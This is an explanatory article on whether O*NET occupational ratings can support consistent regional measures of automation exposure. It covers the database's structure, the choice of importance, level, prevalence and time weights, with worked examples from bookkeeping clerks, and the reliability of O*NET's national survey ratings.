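# Can occupational skill taxonomies such as O*NET support consistent measurement of automation exposure across regions?

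## What is O*NET, and how is it used to measure automation exposure?

The Occupational Information Network (O*NET) is the United States Department of Labor's database of roughly 900 occupations. For each occupation, it lists tasks and gives numerical ratings of the skills, abilities, knowledge and activities involved. The department maintains it mainly for career guidance, training programmes and public employment services, the uses that O*NET (2024) cited in its application to renew its surveys. Economists also use it to estimate automation exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's work that a technology could do or speed up. They then average the estimates, weighted by local employment, to get a figure for a county, state or country. In their review of this research, *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that most studies take their information about tasks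 from O*NET.

Regional figures of this kind assume that exposure can be compared across places. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), which measures AI exposure for American counties, states that because its index starts from skills rather than jobs, "it can be consistently compared across geographies, industries, and occupation clusters". The reasoning seems to be that job titles vary between employers and towns, which makes job counts hard to compare between places. O*NET describes every occupation using the same list of skills, so a measure built on that list should mean the same thing everywhere.

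O*NET uses the same list of terms to describe every occupation, but it is much less clear whether this makes measures of automation exposure consistent across regions. A common vocabulary lets people in different regions describe their work in the same terms, but for the most part nobody has produced those descriptions for each region.

### What the database contains

O*NET replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, whose last edition appeared in 1991 and described 12,000 occupations one by one. O*NET covers far fewer occupations and describes them all with the same variables. According to O*NET's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this common framework "provides a basis for cross-occupational comparisons". For example, users can compare how much of a skill lawyers and paralegals need. Some users have gone further, on their own initiative, and used the database to compare places.

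Every O*NET occupation has a code, such as 23-1011.00 for lawyers. The first six digits come from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which all federal agencies must use when they collect occupational data. O*NET adds the last two to separate finer occupations within a SOC category. Because the government also counts workers by SOC code, an analyst can join O*NET's ratings to local employment figures without having to decide which job titles belong together.

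The current O*NET release, 31.0, came out in August 2026. O*NET's download page lists 1,016 occupation titles, of which 923 are "data-level occupations", the term O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* uses for those on which the programme gathers data. As of this release, 912 occupations have data from workers or occupational experts, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

The variables themselves make up the "content model". The National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010), part of a review of the whole system, defines a descriptor as any one of these variables, such as a particular skill, aptitude or education requirement. The families that matter for exposure research are these:

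| Family | Descriptors | Example | Form of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | Writing | Importance and level |
| Abilities | 52 | Manual dexterity | Importance and level |
| Knowledge | 33 | Economics and accounting | Importance and level |
| Work activities | 41 | Getting information | Importance and level |
| Work context | 57 | Time spent sitting | Mostly shares of respondents choosing each answer |

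Since May 2026, O*NET has split its 35 skills into two files, one for 10 "essential" skills such as reading and mathematics and one for 25 "transferable" skills such as time management. Older studies use them as a single list. A future release will expand the work context family from 57 elements to 81, including new ones for remote work, screen exposure and electronic monitoring. Excluding work context, the table lists 161 descriptors with two ratings each, so every fully rated occupation has 322 ratings.

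A task statement, by contrast, describes something that workers in one particular occupation do, such as "Reconcile records of bank transactions". Release 31.0 has 18,838 of them, about twenty per data-level occupation. Because statements written for different occupations do not match, O*NET groups them under shared activities. It uses 24,087 links to connect the tasks to 2,087 detailed work activities, which fall under 332 intermediate activities and then under the 41 general ones in the table. A detailed activity such as "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data" can therefore appear under any occupation whose workers check figures. Analysts who want to score work once and reuse the score across the economy often score these detailed activities.

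### The two scales

Importance runs from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("extremely important"). Level runs from 0 to 7 and measures how much of the descriptor an occupation requires. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with the skill "speaking", which is important to both lawyers and paralegals, though lawyers need a higher level of it.

The public website converts both scales to a range of 0 to 100 with the formula

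S = (O − L) / (H − L) × 100

where O is the original rating and L and H are the lowest and highest values the scale allows. An importance rating of 3 becomes 50, because (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) is one half. A level rating of 5 becomes 71. On this converted scale lawyers have a speaking level of 70 and paralegals 54. To give such numbers some meaning, O*NET attaches examples to points on the scale: greeting tourists and explaining the sights marks 28, interviewing job applicants marks 57, and arguing a case before the Supreme Court marks 85.

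Each descriptor has its own examples, so a level of 57 in speaking is not comparable to a level of 57 in manual dexterity. Level ratings can rank occupations on one skill, but they cannot show that an occupation needs more speaking than dexterity. If at least 75% of raters call a descriptor "not important" for an occupation, O*NET marks the level rating as not relevant.

### A bookkeeping clerk's entry

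Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, of whom the United States had about 1.6 million in 2024, are one example. In January 2026, O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* listed 28 tasks. Operating computers with accounting software had the highest importance score, 94 out of 100, followed by preparing payroll at 93 and checking figures and postings for accuracy at 92.

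Yet O*NET classes payroll as a "supplemental" task. A task is "core" only if at least 67% of the workers surveyed rate it relevant to their own job and its average importance is at least 3 on the original scale, which is 50 after conversion. Of the clerk's 28 tasks, 13 are core and 15 supplemental. All 15 supplemental tasks have importance scores of 64 or more, so each must have fallen below the relevance threshold, meaning that roughly a third or more of the clerks did not consider it part of their job. The job titles that workers reported also suggest that this one entry covers different jobs, since they include accounts payable clerk, accounts receivable clerk and accounting technician.

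The profile also covers skills, knowledge and work activities, and some of the ratings are odd. Among skills, mathematics is highest at 60, which corresponds to about 3.4 on the original scale, followed by active listening, critical thinking and reading comprehension at 56. Repairing and troubleshooting are rated 0. Among areas of knowledge, customer and personal service is highest at 80, compared with 59 for economics and accounting. Working with computers is the highest-rated work activity, at 87. The July 2026 O*NET OnLine entry also lists 20 detailed work activities, from operating office equipment to reconciling records of financial transactions.

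Arithmetic appears as a skill (mathematics, 60), an area of knowledge (mathematics, 71) and two abilities (mathematical reasoning, 72, and number facility, 63). An exposure measure built from skills will give arithmetic a different weight from one built from abilities, though analysts can fairly describe both as using O*NET. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that exposure measures differ according to which O*NET variables their makers choose.

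For questions about work context, as for the question about how much education a new hire needs, O*NET reports the spread of answers instead of an average. Among respondents with the same occupation code, 34% said they spend their time using their hands to handle or control objects continually or almost continually, and 46% said they never do.

### One rating for the whole country

O*NET gives each occupation a single national rating on each scale for each skill, ability, knowledge area and work activity. O*NET's *Essential Skills* documents a file in which each row holds the rating for one occupation, one skill and one scale. The file also has columns for the sample size, the standard error, the bounds of a 95% confidence interval, a low-precision warning, the date and the source (workers, occupational experts or trained analysts), but none for state or county. Researchers therefore can't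 use these ratings to compare how important writing is to bookkeeping clerks in Manhattan and in rural Kansas.

The claim also covers industries, and O*NET does not publish separate ratings for those either. O*NET's *Appendix 3. Key to Occupation Level Metadata* describes survey records that include the industry of the sampled establishments, but only as unweighted percentages of respondents. The records do not include region.

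Visitors to the O*NET website can look up wages, employment trends, training, licensing and job openings for their own area, but the skill ratings do not change by area. In its guidance, the programme warns users against treating O*NET information as the requirements of any specific employer.

O*NET's vocabulary can be used to describe jobs in different places. O*NET publishes its questionnaires, and a company can use them to rate its own jobs. A county could also use them to survey a sample of its clerks, which would give it local ratings in the same vocabulary. Exposure studies usually apply the national ratings to every place instead, assuming that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. Most arguments for or against regional exposure figures depend on this fixed-content assumption.

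This assumption may well be close to the truth for some occupations, but analysts cannot test it with the published ratings, because a test would need at least two values per occupation and the ratings contain only one.

### From ratings to a regional figure

The route from the database to a ranking of counties has four steps.

1. Score each skill or task. The analyst gives every skill or task k an automatability score a(k), here between 0 and 1, for how far a technology can perform it.
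2. Average within the occupation. The occupation score E(o) is the weighted average of those scores, where w(o,k) is the weight of item k in occupation o, usually an O*NET importance rating: E(o) = Σ w(o,k) · a(k) / Σ w(o,k).
3. Average across local employment. If s(r,o) is the share of region r's workers who belong to occupation o, the region's exposure is R(r) = Σ s(r,o) · E(o). Some studies use shares of wages instead.
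4. Compare places, by subtracting one R from another or by ranking them.

Researchers have scored exposure in very different ways. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate O*NET tasks and counted a task as highly exposed if ChatGPT rated itself able to do it at equal quality in half the time. Webb (2020) took verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task statements. Felten and colleagues started from abilities, using a crowd-sourced table of how closely each one relates to applications such as image recognition. All three then used O*NET's importance ratings to combine the task or ability scores into scores for occupations.

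In a small example with invented automatability scores, an analyst rates three of the clerk's skills: mathematics at 0.9, reading comprehension at 0.8 and speaking at 0.4. Weighting these by the skills' importance scores (60, 56 and 53) gives an occupation score of (54 + 44.8 + 21.2) / 169, or 0.71. Suppose two counties employ only clerks and electricians, and the electricians' score is 0.30. If clerks make up 20% of workers in the first county and 10% in the second, the first county's exposure is 0.382 and the second's is 0.341, about four percentage points lower.

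All of that gap comes from the number of clerks. In general, the difference between region r and region q is

R(r) − R(q) = Σ [s(r,o) − s(q,o)] · E(o)

and the only local quantities in this expression are employment shares. Suppose the clerks in one county mostly deal with customers at a counter while those in the other enter invoices all day. The figures do not change. Nor would they change if one county's electricians wired new houses and the other's serviced a chemical plant.

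When applied to regions, an index described as "skill-based rather than job-based" depends on job categories as much as any other kind. The analyst scores skills and averages them within each occupation, so a county's exposure is calculated from a single number per occupation and a count of people in each occupation. The index of Chopra and colleagues also has this form, since their formula combines skills into one exposure value for each occupation. Such an index can show whether a place has more of its workers in occupations that score highly on national ratings, but it doesn't show which skills workers use in that place.

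### Exposure, adoption and job loss

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress that exposure scores describe what a technology could do, not whether employers will adopt it or what would then happen to workers. The scores contain no information on costs, wages, or the legal and cultural reasons why a firm might hold back. They also assume that work stays organised as it is now, but firms that adopt a major technology often reorganise work around it, so some tasks disappear without being automated. Bank tellers, for example, moved from handling cash to serving customers, and a score based on their old tasks would have been a poor guide to that outcome. The review concludes that exposure scores have no commonly accepted interpretation, since a high score might mean that an occupation will disappear or only that it will change.

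The O*NET OnLine entry for bookkeeping clerks illustrates the gap between exposure and adoption. Asked how automated their job already is, 21% of clerks said highly automated, 27% said moderately, 17% said slightly, and 35% said not at all. Any occupation-level exposure measure assigns all of these clerks the same score.

Exposure scores are even further from measuring job loss. In its projections for 2024 to 2034, since replaced by a newer set, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment of these clerks to fall by 6%, but still expected about 170,000 openings a year because people retire or move to other work. An exposure score does not forecast employment, so the two numbers cannot directly confirm or contradict each other. Outcomes so far have also differed between countries. Chopra and colleagues cite American payroll data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by a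 relative 13% in AI-exposed occupations, while Danish evidence reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues shows effects of less than 1%.

So even a perfect ranking of counties by exposure would not rank them by expected layoffs. Chopra and colleagues accept this and liken their index to a map of earthquake zones, which identifies places at risk without predicting when earthquakes will happen. The analogy is fair about timing, but it slightly overstates how much local evidence the index uses, since seismologists measure the ground in each place and the exposure map has only national scores and local headcounts.

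### Three meanings of "consistent"

The claim that exposure can be "consistently compared" is ambiguous, and its truth depends a great deal on how one reads the word.

Consistent measurement might mean applying the same scores, weights and formula to every county. O*NET makes this easy within the United States because workers are classified by SOC code, and each code links to the same national ratings in every county. Two analysts who start from the same files and automatability scores should get the same answer.

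A stricter reading is that a figure means the same thing everywhere, so that an exposure of 0.38 stands for the same share of automatable work in one county as in another. This requires the fixed-content assumption to hold at least roughly, but the scores don't have to be correct. If the true score for clerks were 0.60 in every county and the analyst used 0.71, the error would be the same everywhere, and the score would still mean the same thing in each county. It would not if the true score were 0.60 in one county and 0.80 in the next.

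Finally, the comparison might need to be precise enough to distinguish the places. A gap between two counties is informative only if it is larger than the uncertainty in their figures.

Describing everyone's skills with one taxonomy usually means that regional exposure figures are calculated the same way, but the figures can still miss differences between regions. Suppose someone estimated the average height of adults in each county by multiplying the national average heights of men and women by the county's shares of men and women. The method would be the same everywhere and anyone could replicate it, but it would rank counties by their share of men and would not detect that people in some counties were unusually tall.

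A uniform procedure does not guarantee precision either. In the example of the clerks and electricians, the gap was 0.041. If the analyst had set the clerks' score ten points too high, the true gap would be 0.031, and if the electricians' score were also ten points too low, it would be 0.021, about half the published figure. Gaps in real rankings are much smaller. If 3,000 counties lay between 0.30 and 0.40, the average gap between one county and the next would be about 0.00003. Using the same scores everywhere helps somewhat, because an error in the clerks' score cancels out between two counties that employ the same proportion of clerks. But counties with adjacent ranks can have quite different mixes of occupations, and between those counties the errors need not cancel.

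## How are skills weighted by importance and prevalence, and does the choice matter?

An occupation score is a weighted average of automatability scores a(k), and the analyst has to choose the weights w(o,k) in the formula

E(o) = Σ w(o,k) · a(k) / Σ w(o,k)

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps an occupation's score between the lowest and highest automatability scores on the list. It also means that only the proportions between the weights matter, so doubling every weight in an occupation doesn't change its score.

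Weights matter more in indexes built from skills or abilities than in those built from tasks. O*NET rates all occupations on the same skills and abilities, and an analyst normally gives each of these one automatability score for the whole economy. Only the weights then distinguish a surgeon from a roofer, and equal weights would give every occupation the same score. Equal weights are at least possible in a task-based index, because each occupation has its own list of tasks, and some headline figures come close to using them. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate that in 47% of occupations, language models could already make half or more of the tasks much quicker. This is a share of tasks, not of working time, so a task that takes hours every day may count no more than one done twice a year.

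### Importance ratings and their floor

The simplest weight is the importance rating as O*NET publishes it, from 1 to 5. Because the scale starts at 1, a skill that every rater calls "not important" still gets a fifth of the weight of an "extremely important" one. If an occupation has five skills rated 4 and thirty rated 1, the five contribute 20 to the sum of the weights and the thirty contribute 30, so 60% of the total weight goes to skills that the raters consider unimportant. Raw importance weights therefore pull every occupation's score towards the unweighted average across all the skills and make occupations look more alike than they are.

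Subtracting 1 from each rating fixes this by giving "not important" a weight of zero. The O*NET website's scores from 0 to 100 have the same effect, because they are the original ratings minus 1, multiplied by 25, and the 25 cancels out of the average. Two analysts who both say they weighted skills by O*NET importance may therefore have used different weights, if one used the website's scores and the other used the original ratings. The choice hardly changes the bookkeeping clerk's score (0.710 with the website's scores and 0.707 with the original ratings) because the three skills have similar ratings.

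It matters a good deal when the ratings are spread out, as in this invented example:

| Skill | Automatability | Importance in occupation A | Importance in occupation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Listening | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Repair | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

With raw weights, A scores (5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1) / 9 = 0.59 and B scores (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.58. With 1 subtracted from each rating, A scores (4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.67 and B scores (2 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.80. The subtraction moves B from slightly less exposed than A to clearly more exposed, although the ratings and the technology are the same.

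The ranking reverses because raw weights give two fifths of B's total to listening and repair, which the raters called unimportant for B. Subtracting 1 from each weight leaves writing as the only skill that counts for B. Subtracting only 0.2 makes the two occupations tie, and subtracting more puts B ahead.

On a plain reading, "not important" should mean no weight, so the rescaled version is easier to defend. But removing the floor makes the score follow the ratings more closely, so it is also more vulnerable to mistakes in them. If B's rating for listening rose from 1 to 2, its rescaled score would drop from 0.80 to 0.67, level with A, whereas its raw score would only drop from 0.58 to 0.55.

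### May one average ordered ratings at all?

Importance ratings are ordered categories. For tasks, O*NET asks workers to rate importance "for performance of the occupation", and *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers get no further definition. The question doesn't establish that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but O*NET assumes equal steps when it averages the answers. Analysts who use these averages as weights make the stronger assumption that the ratios between them are meaningful. Those ratios depend on the scale, since a 5 counts as much as five 1s with raw weights, but as much as four 2s if the weights are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0.

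Strictly speaking, a conclusion drawn from an ordered scale is justified only if it holds for any set of numbers that keeps the categories in the same order. The comparison of A and B fails this test. If an analyst replaces the ratings 1, 3 and 5 with their squares, 1, 9 and 25, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.70. The order of the ratings alone therefore cannot establish which occupation is more exposed.

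Requiring equal steps between ratings is a demanding standard, and much ordinary survey research would fail it too. A reasonable compromise is to treat the steps as roughly equal and then check whether the result holds under other spacings. Some analysts instead apply a threshold, for example by keeping only high-importance tasks. That avoids the assumption of equal steps, but it treats two tasks just either side of the threshold as if they were very different.

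### The AI Occupational Exposure index

The standard index built from abilities is the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) constructed in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*.

1. They chose ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation and language modelling, on which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, had recorded progress.
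2. They surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about how closely each application relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. This gave a relatedness score x(i,j) between 0 and 1 for application i and ability j.
3. They added up the ten scores for each ability: A(j) = Σ x(i,j). An ability that scored 0.5 on every application would get 5.0.
4. For each occupation k they averaged these totals, weighting each ability by its level L times its importance I: AIOE(k) = Σ A(j) · L(j,k) · I(j,k) / Σ L(j,k) · I(j,k).
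5. They averaged the results for 832 detailed occupations into 774 six-digit SOC occupations, and standardised them to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

Because of the last step, an AIOE of zero means average exposure rather than no exposure, and the figure is not a share of work.

For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 and a level of 4.88, which multiply to a weight of about 22. Speed of limb movement has an importance of 1 and a level of 0, so its weight is zero. Multiplying by level therefore removes the importance scale's floor of 1 without subtraction. Felten and colleagues also divide each rating by the maximum of its scale to weight importance and level equally, but this doesn't change the result because the same constants appear in the numerator and denominator and cancel.

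The denominator has a very large effect on the rankings. Felten and colleagues left it out of an earlier version of the method, which added up the weighted scores. In that version, surgeons rank third among all occupations and physicists fourth, both more than three standard deviations above the mean. When the formula divides by the sum of the weights, physicists rank 61st and surgeons 387th, just below average. Surgeons need a wide range of cognitive, physical and sensory abilities, so a sum gives them a high total, while physicists rely on a narrower and mostly cognitive set. The sum measures how much AI-related ability a job calls for. Only the average makes sense for a measure meant to describe a share of an occupation's work, because it measures how large a part of the job's abilities AI relates to.

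Abilities with a small share of the weight can also affect an occupation's score. Cognitive abilities make up 80% of the weight for both accountants and mathematical technicians, against about 57% in the median occupation. Yet accountants are at the 99th percentile of the AIOE and mathematical technicians are at the 68th. Felten and colleagues attribute the gap to the remaining 20% of the weight. Sensory abilities, such as vision and hearing, make up 91% of that remainder for accountants and 53% for mathematical technicians. Survey respondents linked sensory abilities to AI more closely than they linked strength or dexterity.

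### Importance and level together

O*NET's level rating measures the degree of an ability that a job requires, not how often workers use it. A tour guide may speak all day at a fairly low level, while a lawyer who spends most of the week reading needs a high level of speaking for the hour in court. Felten and colleagues, however, call the level rating "prevalence" and describe low-rated abilities as ones workers use less often.

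Using level as a weight has two problems. First, levels are not comparable across abilities, but a weighted average over an occupation's abilities treats them as if they were. Second, the weight rises with level while the automatability score stays the same, so an occupation that needs very advanced reasoning is rated as more exposed than one that needs a little. This is sensible if exposure means that AI is relevant to the work, but odd if it means that a technology can do the work, since advanced uses are usually harder to automate.

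These objections matter less in practice because importance and level are closely correlated. Their correlation across occupations averages above 0.9, and Felten and colleagues found the AIOE largely consistent when they used either one alone. Multiplying the two does widen the differences between abilities. An ability rated 4 on both scales gets four times the weight of one rated 2 on both (16 versus 4), while either rating alone would give it twice the weight. If writing, listening and repair had levels of 5, 3 and 0 in occupation A and 3, 0 and 0 in occupation B, the scores would be 0.69 and 0.80, close to the result of subtracting 1.

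### What prevalence can mean

In its ordinary sense prevalence is how common something is, but a skill can be common in quite different ways.

One measure of a skill's prevalence is the share of occupations that need it. Suppose that half of all occupations need writing, all need listening and a fifth need repair, so their prevalences are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Multiplying the rescaled importance weights by these prevalences gives A a score of (2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.60. A's score falls from 0.67 because listening, which is less automatable, now has as much weight as writing. B's score stays at 0.80 because writing is the only skill with any weight in B, so its prevalence cancels out.

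It is unclear why importance should be multiplied by prevalence. Suppose occupation C, a repairer, has importance ratings of 1 for writing, 3 for listening and 5 for repair. Its rescaled score is (2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.20. Multiplying by prevalence changes this to (2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) / 2.8 = 0.31. The repairer's exposure rises by more than half only because repair is uncommon in other occupations. If the aim is to give more influence to skills that many workers use, the later averaging over employment already does this, and including prevalence in the occupation score counts it twice. Prevalence also depends on how finely the classification divides work, because small and large occupations count equally.

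A more useful quantity is the share of workers within an occupation who use a skill or perform a task. O*NET collects this for tasks, as the percentage of workers who call a task relevant to their job, but not for skills. Combining importance with this share would give less weight to tasks such as payroll for bookkeeping clerks, which seems right because many clerks do not do payroll, even though it rates high on importance.

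Finally, prevalence can mean how often a worker does a task. O*NET asks workers to place each task in one of seven categories from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". As *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) explains, it then publishes the percentage who chose each category, so an analyst can separate how many workers do a task from how often they do it. An average combines the two. If 10% of workers do a task seven times a day and the rest never do it, the average is 0.7 times a day, the same as if 70% do it once a day and the rest never do. In the first case, the small group may have a different job. To define frequent tasks, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* has to set both the categories that count as frequent and the share of workers who must choose them.

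### Weighting by relative specialisation

An analyst can also do the reverse of multiplying by prevalence and ask which skills an occupation relies on more than others do. Trade economists use the same calculation, under the name of revealed comparative advantage, to find the goods in which a country specialises. If v(o,k) is the importance of skill k in occupation o, then

specialisation(o,k) = [skill k's share of all importance in occupation o] / [skill k's share of all importance in the economy]

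A value above 1 means that the occupation relies on the skill more than average. Listening scores near 1 in almost every occupation because nearly all jobs require it, while repair scores well above 1 in the few that need it. This works well for describing what is distinctive about an occupation, but it is less suitable for measuring how much of its work a technology could do. Workers may spend much of the day on reading and writing, which a measure of specialisation is designed to discount because other occupations involve them too.

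The floor of the importance scale causes a problem here too. If A and B were the whole economy, raw ratings would give repair a specialisation of 1.4 in B, the highest of B's three skills, even though the raters called it not important. This happens because B's ratings add up to so little that repair's rating of 1 is a fifth of the total. The table compares the results of all these choices for the two occupations. Repair drops out in the last row because neither occupation needs it.

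| Weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Raw importance | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Importance squared | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Importance minus 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Importance × level | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| (Importance minus 1) × share of occupations | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Relative specialisation, raw importance | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Relative specialisation, importance minus 1 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

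### Weighting tasks by working time

Task-based indexes often use a cruder weight than importance. Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings of O*NET tasks are the most widely used, give a core task a weight of 1 and a supplemental task a weight of 0.5. Bookkeeping clerks have 13 core and 15 supplemental tasks, so the weights add up to 20.5. Each core task counts for 4.9% of the score, and each supplemental task, such as payroll, counts for 2.4% regardless of its importance.

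If exposure is meant to be a share of an occupation's work, the natural weight for each task is its share of working time. O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, and importance ratings are no substitute for that. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of barbers, who rate both sterilising instruments and cutting hair as highly important but presumably spend much longer cutting hair.

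Several researchers have tried to estimate the share of working time each task takes from how often it is done. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, gave each of the seven frequency categories a value and scaled the results so that the shares for a job's tasks add up to one. A task that everyone in the job does hourly might then make up 10% of it. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, also derive shares that sum to one from O*NET's questions on relevance and frequency. These shares don't account for how long a task takes each time, so a phone call and a data analysis count the same if they happen equally often.

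Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate the missing durations. They convert the frequency answers into times per day, counting "hourly or more" as seven and "daily" as one. They ask the language model GPT-5.2 which task in each pair within an occupation takes longer to do once, and combine the answers into a ranking. They then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to look for durations that fit the ranking and make the day's work add up to seven hours.

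These are estimates, not measurements. For 64% of occupations, the program had no solution until the researchers dropped part of the ranking. They tested the ranking with 52 workers in five occupations and found rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual workers agreed with their own group about as closely, so the method does roughly as well as asking one person in the job.

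If the time estimates are roughly right, the usual weights are poor guides to how much time workers spend on each task. The distinction between core and supplemental tasks explains only 1.3% of the variation in estimated time. Importance is a better guide, ranking tasks similarly to time in 504 of 876 occupations, with an average rank correlation of 0.47 among those. Frequency alone is significantly related to time in only 131 occupations, and the relationship there is negative on average, which implies that the tasks workers do most often tend to be quick. Part of this may come from the method, since the program favors solutions with a large gap between the longest and shortest tasks. But a version that favored even shares did not substantially change the exposure results.

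### How far occupation scores move

Changing the weights can change individual scores substantially. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced core and supplemental weights with time shares, the exposed share of massage therapists' work fell from 44% to 16%, because AI can help with treatment plans and records but not with the massage. The share for forest and conservation workers fell from 29% to about 4%. For actuaries it rose from 37% to 89%, because a few analytical tasks fill most of their day and the many tasks that involve talking to people are short. Of the 25 most exposed occupations, 11 dropped out of the list, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs. The 25 least exposed occupations stayed the same.

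Weighting by time lowered exposure for most occupations. RAND (2023) similarly found that tasks workers do less often have the highest exposure to technology patents, so a measure that ignores frequency will tend to overstate exposure.

In other tests, the choice of weights made very little difference. *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures* scored all O*NET tasks for how far they take place on a computer, and its supplement compares several ways of averaging those scores. Importance weights and equal weights gave occupation scores with a correlation of 0.979. Scores based only on high-importance tasks had a correlation of 0.937 with the importance-weighted scores. The study also counted "newly exposed" occupations, those with above-median scores on its own measure but not on the AIOE. The count ranged from 36 to 57 depending on the method,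 but switching between equal and importance weights never changed it by more than one. The rest of the range came from how the study combined its different ratings of each task. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, note that Massenkoff and McCrory, who built an exposure measure from records of Claude use, found that weighting by time made little difference to their estimates.

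These results look contradictory, but a little algebra largely reconciles them. The difference between a weighted score and an equally weighted one is

E(weighted) − E(equal) = Cov(w, a) / mean(w)

where the covariance runs over the tasks of one occupation. Weights change a score only if they vary, and only if the tasks with large weights are systematically more or less automatable than the others. Importance ratings vary little among the tasks on an occupation's list. For bookkeeping clerks the highest is less than twice the lowest, even on the website's scale. Working time varies far more, and among actuaries the long tasks are also the exposed ones. As for the measure based on Claude use, Mouchel and colleagues report that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match have a score above zero. Where nearly all of an occupation's tasks score zero, no weighting can move its average far, which may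 be why time made so little difference.

Highly correlated scores can still differ in rankings and levels. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) updated the AIOE by setting the weight of nine of the ten AI applications to zero, keeping only language modelling. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the original AIOE, yet only four of the original top 20 occupations remained in the top 20, and telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors in first place. In *Digitised workflows*, importance and equal weights gave almost perfectly correlated scores that differed by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 5, or about 6% of the scale.

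O*NET had no importance rating for 845 tasks, 4.5% of the total, so the same study gave these tasks equal weights within their occupations. Because importance and equal weights correlate so highly across all 923 occupations, the study concludes that this made minimal difference. This is persuasive for the overall picture but less so for the particular occupations with missing ratings, because the study did not compare different ways of filling the gaps.

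The choice of weights also matters less than how much credit a task gets if AI could speed it up only with additional software or image capabilities. Mouchel and colleagues varied this credit. Using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, they found that the number of Americans in occupations with exposure above 0.5 rose from 5.5 million with no credit to 74.1 million with full credit.

Changing the weights can reverse a comparison between regions because it affects some occupations' scores more than others. When time shares replace core and supplemental weights, the score rises from 0.757 to 0.803 for bookkeeping clerks and from 0.370 to 0.889 for actuaries. If two counties are alike except that 1% of workers are bookkeeping clerks in one and actuaries in the other, the county with the clerks is 0.4 percentage points more exposed with core and supplemental weights but 0.1 points less exposed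 with time shares.

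## How reliable are the O*NET ratings?

The weights in an occupation score are averages of people's judgements, and who makes those judgements varies by descriptor. Eight trained analysts rate the skills and abilities of each occupation. Workers in the occupation or experts on it rate its knowledge areas, work activities, work context and tasks. An index built from abilities, such as the AIOE, therefore depends on the analysts' ratings, while one that weights tasks by importance depends on ratings from workers or experts.

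*O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities* (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2025) gives the programme's reasons for dividing the ratings between workers and analysts. Workers know best what they do each day, but analysts probably have a better grasp of what terms such as "inductive reasoning" mean. Some workers may also inflate their ratings, hoping to influence decisions about pay or training.

### How O*NET surveys workers

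The main survey samples workplaces first and then people within them. O*NET describes the procedure in its 2024 application to renew the surveys:

1. The survey contractor, RTI International, starts from a commercial list of about 18 million American workplaces. It uses federal employment statistics to find out which industries employ each occupation.
2. It draws a random sample of workplaces, favouring industries where the occupation is common.
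3. A caller asks someone at each workplace to list the employees in the chosen occupations, and a computer picks names at random, at most eight per occupation and 20 per workplace.
4. Each selected worker receives one of three questionnaires (on knowledge, work activities or work context) and a list of the occupation's tasks to rate.
5. O*NET aims for 20 completed copies of each questionnaire and treats an occupation as finished once it has 15 usable ones.

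Since everyone gets the task list, an occupation surveyed this way has at least 45 people answering about tasks but may have only 15 answering about work activities. The reliability of such a small sample depends on how much the answers vary and whether the respondents were really chosen at random. The size of the occupation makes little difference. A random sample of 15 would be about as informative for the 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks as it would be if there were only 16,000 of them.

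The sample leaves out some workers by design. A few bricklayers work for hospitals, but surveying hospitals to find them would be inefficient, so the survey only has to cover industries that together employ at least half of an occupation's workers. O*NET tested this rule on 18 occupations by cutting coverage from at least 80% to 50%, and found no systematic change in the results. The test is reassuring about national averages but less so about comparisons between industries, because the survey may never reach workers in industries that employ few people in their occupation.

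### Does the sample represent any smaller area?

O*NET's ratings are national averages, with no separate ratings for regions. O*NET sets targets for how many respondents should come from each census region, size of business and industry division, so that the sample resembles the national workforce. The weights also adjust for differences in response between, for example, urban and rural workplaces. O*NET states that it produces no estimates for subgroups, partly to protect respondents' identities and partly because the samples are too small.

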